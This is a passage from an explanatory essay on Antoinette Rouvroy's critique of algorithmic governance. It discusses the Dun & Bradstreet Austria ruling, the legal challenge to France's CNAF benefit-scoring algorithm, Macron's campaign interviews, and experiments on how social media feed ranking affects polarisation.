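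### Two cases in court

The ruling closest to the loan example came from the Court of Justice of the European Union on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. The court held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the outcome may be. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

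In Rouvroy's loan example, the ruling might require the bank to tell the applicant that the same person at another address would have got the money. This would show her the norm she could not see, which contradicts the claim that such norms are undetectable. She still wouldn't learn who else the bank refused, and the ruling doesn't forbid the bank to use addresses. It also helps only people who know there was a decision. Companies can also face penalties, such as the one of nearly 825 million euros that Uber incurred over automated decisions, according to *Décisions automatisées*, a notice from the French data protection authority, CNIL.

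The French case against the CNAF, the national family benefits fund, is a better test of whether people can organise. The fund uses an algorithm to score recipients and choose whom to check. On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul a decision by the fund's director. The organisations included the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France, a disability association and a lawyers' union. Among other things, they argue that the algorithm discriminates by sex because it targets single-parent families.

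Ten more organisations joined the coalition in January 2026. According to Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), the 25 members include groups of affected people, unions and human rights organisations, and the coalition now wants the court to ban the algorithm. Some members also appear to be behind Espace de droits, a website that helps people appeal against benefit decisions and ask for explanations.

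People whom an algorithm had profiled did organise, but they were well placed to do so. Single parents and disabled people are widely recognised groups, and they had associations long before the fund had a score. The case therefore refutes the claim that profiling always prevents collective action, but it offers little evidence about whether people profiled by their shopping habits and forum visits could organise.

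The challenge also produced information. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) reports that the fund published the source code of the algorithm in use on 15 January 2026, after refusing to disclose it. The claimants had meanwhile obtained an internal study from 2025 which, they say, acknowledges discriminatory effects. But five days after publishing the code, the fund was still defending its secrecy in court, according to La Quadrature du Net.

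The fund published a new model, in use only since January 2026. The lawsuit had begun against its predecessor, which dated from 2018. On 28 January, La Quadrature du Net formally requested the old model's code, and it had received no reply when it filed its next observations. The fourth part of Rouvroy's argument fits this case fairly well, because the model changed while critics were still challenging it. However, officials replaced the model; it did not change through machine learning. According to Solidaires (2026), a trade union federation, the claimants expected in January that a public hearing would take place in the spring of 2026. They also wanted the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU court, so that a ruling would apply across Europe.

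The Cnaf has presented the change as progress, describing the 2026 algorithm as "more transparent" in a press kit on its 2025 results. The press kit also reports 29.2 million checks and 508.8 million euros of detected fraud in 2025, up from 449.2 million euros the year before. The fund has an ethics committee that includes associations of benefit users. Publishing the code answers a real objection and makes outside scrutiny easier, but it does not address the coalition's larger objection to scoring vulnerable people at all.

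Other agencies have taken up the practice. The French employment service, France Travail, has tested an algorithm that ranks suspicious files for checking, as reported in Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026). The trial covered 7,000 files, and the tool could eventually apply to more than six million people.

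## What is lost of politics and shared public space

Rouvroy distinguishes optimisation from politics. She told the Green European Journal that optimisation keeps the present state of affairs as favourable as possible to certain interests, while politics is about "transcending the current state of affairs". In her terms, an employment service is optimising when it improves the software that picks out suspicious files, but how much support unemployed people should get is a political question that no improvement to the software will settle.

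### Optimisation against politics

Before anyone can optimise, somebody has to choose an objective function, the quantity to maximise or minimise, and a set of permitted options. For benefit checks, the options could be all the lists of files that inspectors have time to check, and the objective function could be the money they recover. Software can search those options far faster than people can. A parliament that raises the benefit or abolishes the checks is changing the objective function and the set of options.

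The contrast is less sharp than Rouvroy makes it, because a new objective can change a great deal. A government that told its planners to minimise carbon emissions would be optimising, and it might transform the country. In a conversation with Athanasiadou and Klumbytė published in 2022, Rouvroy sees only a set of objective functions side by side, each serving the profits of its own sector, with nothing above them to set limits. People who never question these objectives, she says, give up the chance to decide whether to use the system at all. Her complaint is therefore mostly about who chooses the objectives and whether anyone can reopen that choice.

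Rouvroy and Berns add that politics means making decisions under uncertainty. If software prevents a problem, there seems to be nothing left to decide. That may be true of a car that cannot exceed the speed limit, but many predictions create decisions. A city that learns which districts will flood has to choose which one to protect first.

### Macron's 25,000 interviews

Rouvroy's example of calculation replacing politics is Emmanuel Macron's first campaign for the French presidency. In a footnote to *La vie n'est pas donnée*, she writes that the campaign used algorithms to process 25,000 individual answers to a door-to-door questionnaire, and that Macron was to derive his programme almost automatically from these answers, which nobody had debated. She objects that this treats political proposals as if they followed mathematically from separate opinions, when they should come from people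 discussing their opinions in public.

The campaign did collect opinions one person at a time. Chwalisz (2018), in *En Marche*, reports that over 5,000 volunteers interviewed 25,000 people, for around 45 minutes each, about their problems, their view of France and the future they wanted. The movement published a 176-page diagnosis and passed the material to its circles of policy experts.

According to VentureBeat's *Meet the French presidential candidate who's using the internet to reinvent politics*, Macron also hired the data firm Liegey Muller Pons early in 2016 to help develop his concept. Its founders had worked for François Hollande in 2012, when their software helped to organise volunteers who knocked on 5 million doors. Organising canvassers is very different from writing policy, and in Chwalisz's account the interviews went to people, not to a program that produced proposals. From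 January 2017 the campaign also had a programme and ideas director, the economist Jean Pisani-Ferry, according to his biography at the Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution.

There was also debate, although it came later. En Marche's *Restitution des ateliers du plan de transformation* (2017) reports 30,000 participants in more than 3,000 workshops from December 2016 onwards, and says the movement favoured "reasoned dialogue" over individual contributions. Rouvroy still calls Macron a candidate in her footnote, so she may have written it before these results came out in February.

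This is the campaign's own account, and the participants belonged to its local committees. They also worked from sheets that already outlined the campaign's proposals, so the programme did not come only from their answers. The committees split 51 to 49 in favour of better-off students paying more for university, and split the same way on compulsory union membership. Somebody had to choose the policy in these cases, because no calculation can derive one from such a split.

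Rouvroy is right about the separate interviews, but the evidence doesn't support her claim about the automatic programme. The national debate that Macron held as president in 2019 supports her argument better. Local meetings produced nearly 10,000 published reports, mostly as images, PDFs and Word files with no common format. Some analysts left out these records of group discussion and worked from the questionnaires, which people had filled in alone, because they were easier to process.

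### Figures that people can argue about

For Desrosières, a figure such as the unemployment rate can be both the basis of a debate and its object. Two politicians may argue from the same rate until one points out that the standard international definition counts a person who worked for one hour in the survey week as employed. People need figures firm enough to argue from, yet they can always question them. Desrosières thought this tension made it hard to explain how a public space is possible.

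Rouvroy and Berns write that this difficulty disappears when software draws its categories from data, but that no public space takes its place. Suppose a model with 200 variables gives one jobseeker a 37% chance of finding work within six months and her neighbour 52%. Neither score is a fact about the country that both could cite, and neither has a public definition that they could dispute.

The older figures still exist, though, and anyone with access to the scores could calculate new ones, such as the average for women over 50 or for each town. These averages would again rest on a convention about whom to group together, which people could dispute. The loss to public debate therefore depends a good deal on what the agency publishes.

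### An overgrown private sphere

Rouvroy and Berns argue that personalisation lets an overgrown private sphere colonise public space. This sphere includes both personal taste, which increasingly decides what each person sees, and private business, which captures attention that could have gone to democratic debate. They quote Eric Schmidt, then head of Google, predicting that people would find it very hard to see or consume anything not tailored to them in some way. They also take up the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's fear that filtering will radicalise opinions and end common experience.

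They argue that sellers use tailoring to try to fit people's desires to the offer, rather than simply to give people what they want. But they concede that surroundings that handle trivial choices might free people for more interesting or altruistic things.

In *La vie n'est pas donnée*, Rouvroy uses the language of theatre to describe what public space requires. People need social masks. A teacher who stays polite to a parent he dislikes is wearing one, and it leaves room for the parts of him it doesn't show. People also need a common stage, where they perform before others and things can go wrong or turn out differently, and they need to meet people, things and events that nobody planned for them.

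Rouvroy's last condition rules out a separate selection for each reader, not selection itself. A newspaper editor selects every story on the front page, perhaps with the owner's interests in mind, but all the readers get the same page, and those who only want the football results have to turn past the war coverage to find them. Masks survive only in part online, since a pseudonym hides a user from other users while the platform still records which posts she lingers over.

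### The common

The second half of the 2013 article explains why unplanned encounters matter. Rouvroy and Berns argue that algorithmic government bypasses subjects and acts on relations. A piece of data links a customer to a purchase, a profile combines many such links, and an institution then adjusts the links between people and their surroundings.

Rouvroy and Berns think algorithmic governmentality only superficially resembles some philosophy they admire. Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) held that relations come before individuals, and that individuals form through these relations and are never finished. Deleuze and Guattari championed the rhizome, a network without a centre or hierarchy, as a way to resist hierarchical societies.

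For Simondon, a relation creates something new because it joins things that do not match. He called this "disparation", a term from the study of vision. Each eye receives a slightly different flat image, and people see depth because the two images differ. Data mining treats a relation as a finished fact and absorbs whatever fails to fit. No group or project takes shape through the relations it records.

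Rouvroy and Berns want to save "the common", a space between people in which they appear before one another and have to speak across their differences. Suppose some parents want their children to play in a courtyard at the hour when a nurse on night shifts is asleep. An app could allot the hours so that they never meet, and everybody might be satisfied, but they would lose the clash that would have made them talk to each other. The common depends on disagreement, which makes it quite different from consensus.

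The nurse might reasonably prefer the app. Rouvroy and Berns offer no test for when a clash is worth having, and they admit they have not resolved the questions they raise.

### What experiments on feeds have found

Researchers can test the fear about radical opinions by changing people's social media feeds at random. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi and colleagues did this with 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their browser extension, which needed no help from the company, used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved them up or down the feed.

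Users who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder, in each case by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. Ranking can therefore change how people feel about their political opponents within days. However, everyone's feed stayed personalised, so the experiment did not test the effect of personalisation itself.

Earlier studies came closer to that question. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports a study, conducted with Meta, of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users during the 2020 US election. For three months, some of them saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. On Facebook, these users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, as Rouvroy and Berns might expect. On both platforms,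 they also saw more untrustworthy content. Their polarisation and political knowledge did not measurably change.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with some 23,000 people. Reducing what users saw from like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on their political attitudes.

A later experiment suggests one reason for these results. Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but those who switched to the chronological feed did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after they left it. Turning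 an algorithm off may therefore reveal little about its earlier effects.

Switching feeds did not measurably change hostility between the parties. This result gives little support to Sunstein's view that users drift apart into hostile camps. It fits better with the other half of Rouvroy and Berns's claim, that private companies shape what ought to be public debate. X's ranking also pushed down posts from traditional news media, one source of shared news.

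Attitude surveys would not detect a loss of common experience, because two people can like each other's parties without having read any of the same stories. Researchers could instead count how many stories people's real feeds have in common. Suppose 100 stories appear in a day and each person reads 20. If an editor picks the same 20 for everybody, any two people share all 20. If each person gets a random 20, two people will share four on average, and personalised feeds for people with opposite tastes could bring that close to zero.

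These experiments also changed the feeds of a few thousand people while politicians and newspapers kept writing for the algorithms everyone else used. They cannot show what would happen if a whole country's feeds changed, and they are even less able to test the claim about the common. If the common depends on people confronting their differences, a calmer feed might weaken it while people report warmer feelings in surveys.

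### Rouvroy's remedies

In the Green European Journal, Rouvroy calls for competition law backed by suitable financial penalties, and contrasts this with the European Union's talk of ethics and AI task forces. Such a law could weaken a company with too much influence over public debate. But smaller companies would still compete for people's attention, and might personalise their feeds even more aggressively.

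Rouvroy says the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, came too late and has the wrong target. It builds a "fortress" around the individual, although power now lies in modelling the possible behaviour of large numbers of people. If 900 of a company's 1,000 customers agree to share their data, the company can build a model from their data and apply much of it to the 100 who refused. Speaking to Athanasiadou and colleagues, she argues that individual consent treats a shared problem as a series of private contracts.

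This is a good objection to relying on consent, but the regulation does not rely on consent alone. A bank that applies a profile to a named customer is processing her personal data, even if it built the profile from anonymous records. Non-profit organisations can also bring complaints on people's behalf. A later EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to addressing Rouvroy's concerns by requiring the largest platforms to assess risks to civic debate and offer a version of each feed that does not use profiling. The experiment on X suggests that this option may do little to reverse the ranked feed's effects on people who have already used it.

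Rouvroy would also change the legal status of data. She calls it toxic waste, because most of it means nothing when companies collect it, and they keep it only in case it proves useful. She wants rules that make companies disclose the data's origin, purpose and destination, and that define how the public may use it. She later told Athanasiadou and colleagues that she meant the comparison as a provocation. The comparison is hard to reconcile with her wish, in the earlier interview, for the EU to invest in its own databases.

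By 2022 Rouvroy was also proposing that consent to data processing should be a collective right as well as an individual one, because government needs the consent of the governed. She does not say who would give the collective consent, or how a minority could refuse. More tentatively, she suggested a transnational constitution that would bind corporations as well as states and protect future generations, who have left no data.

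Courts and parliaments already provide some of what Rouvroy wants. In *La vie n'est pas donnée*, she accepts that much behaviour is predictable, but thinks that how people account for it afterwards is not. A trial gives them an occasion to give that account. She values the slowness of trials and the inelegance of parliamentary debate because both leave gaps that people have to fill by speaking and interpreting. But someone who cannot pay the rent while she waits for a ruling on her benefits would find that slowness harder to admire.

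Rouvroy puts more hope in local action than in online protest, which she says feeds the system it attacks. She recommends being less fascinated by AI and getting together to build a house or plant a vegetable garden. She cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that AI will never be more intelligent than a cat. That view is now out of date, but her argument does not depend on it, since people still have to decide what even a very capable system is for. A shared garden would meet her conditions for public space fairly well, because the gardeners work on a common project with neighbours whom no software picked for them. But they would still need courts and parliaments to change how a bank scores them or how a platform ranks their news.
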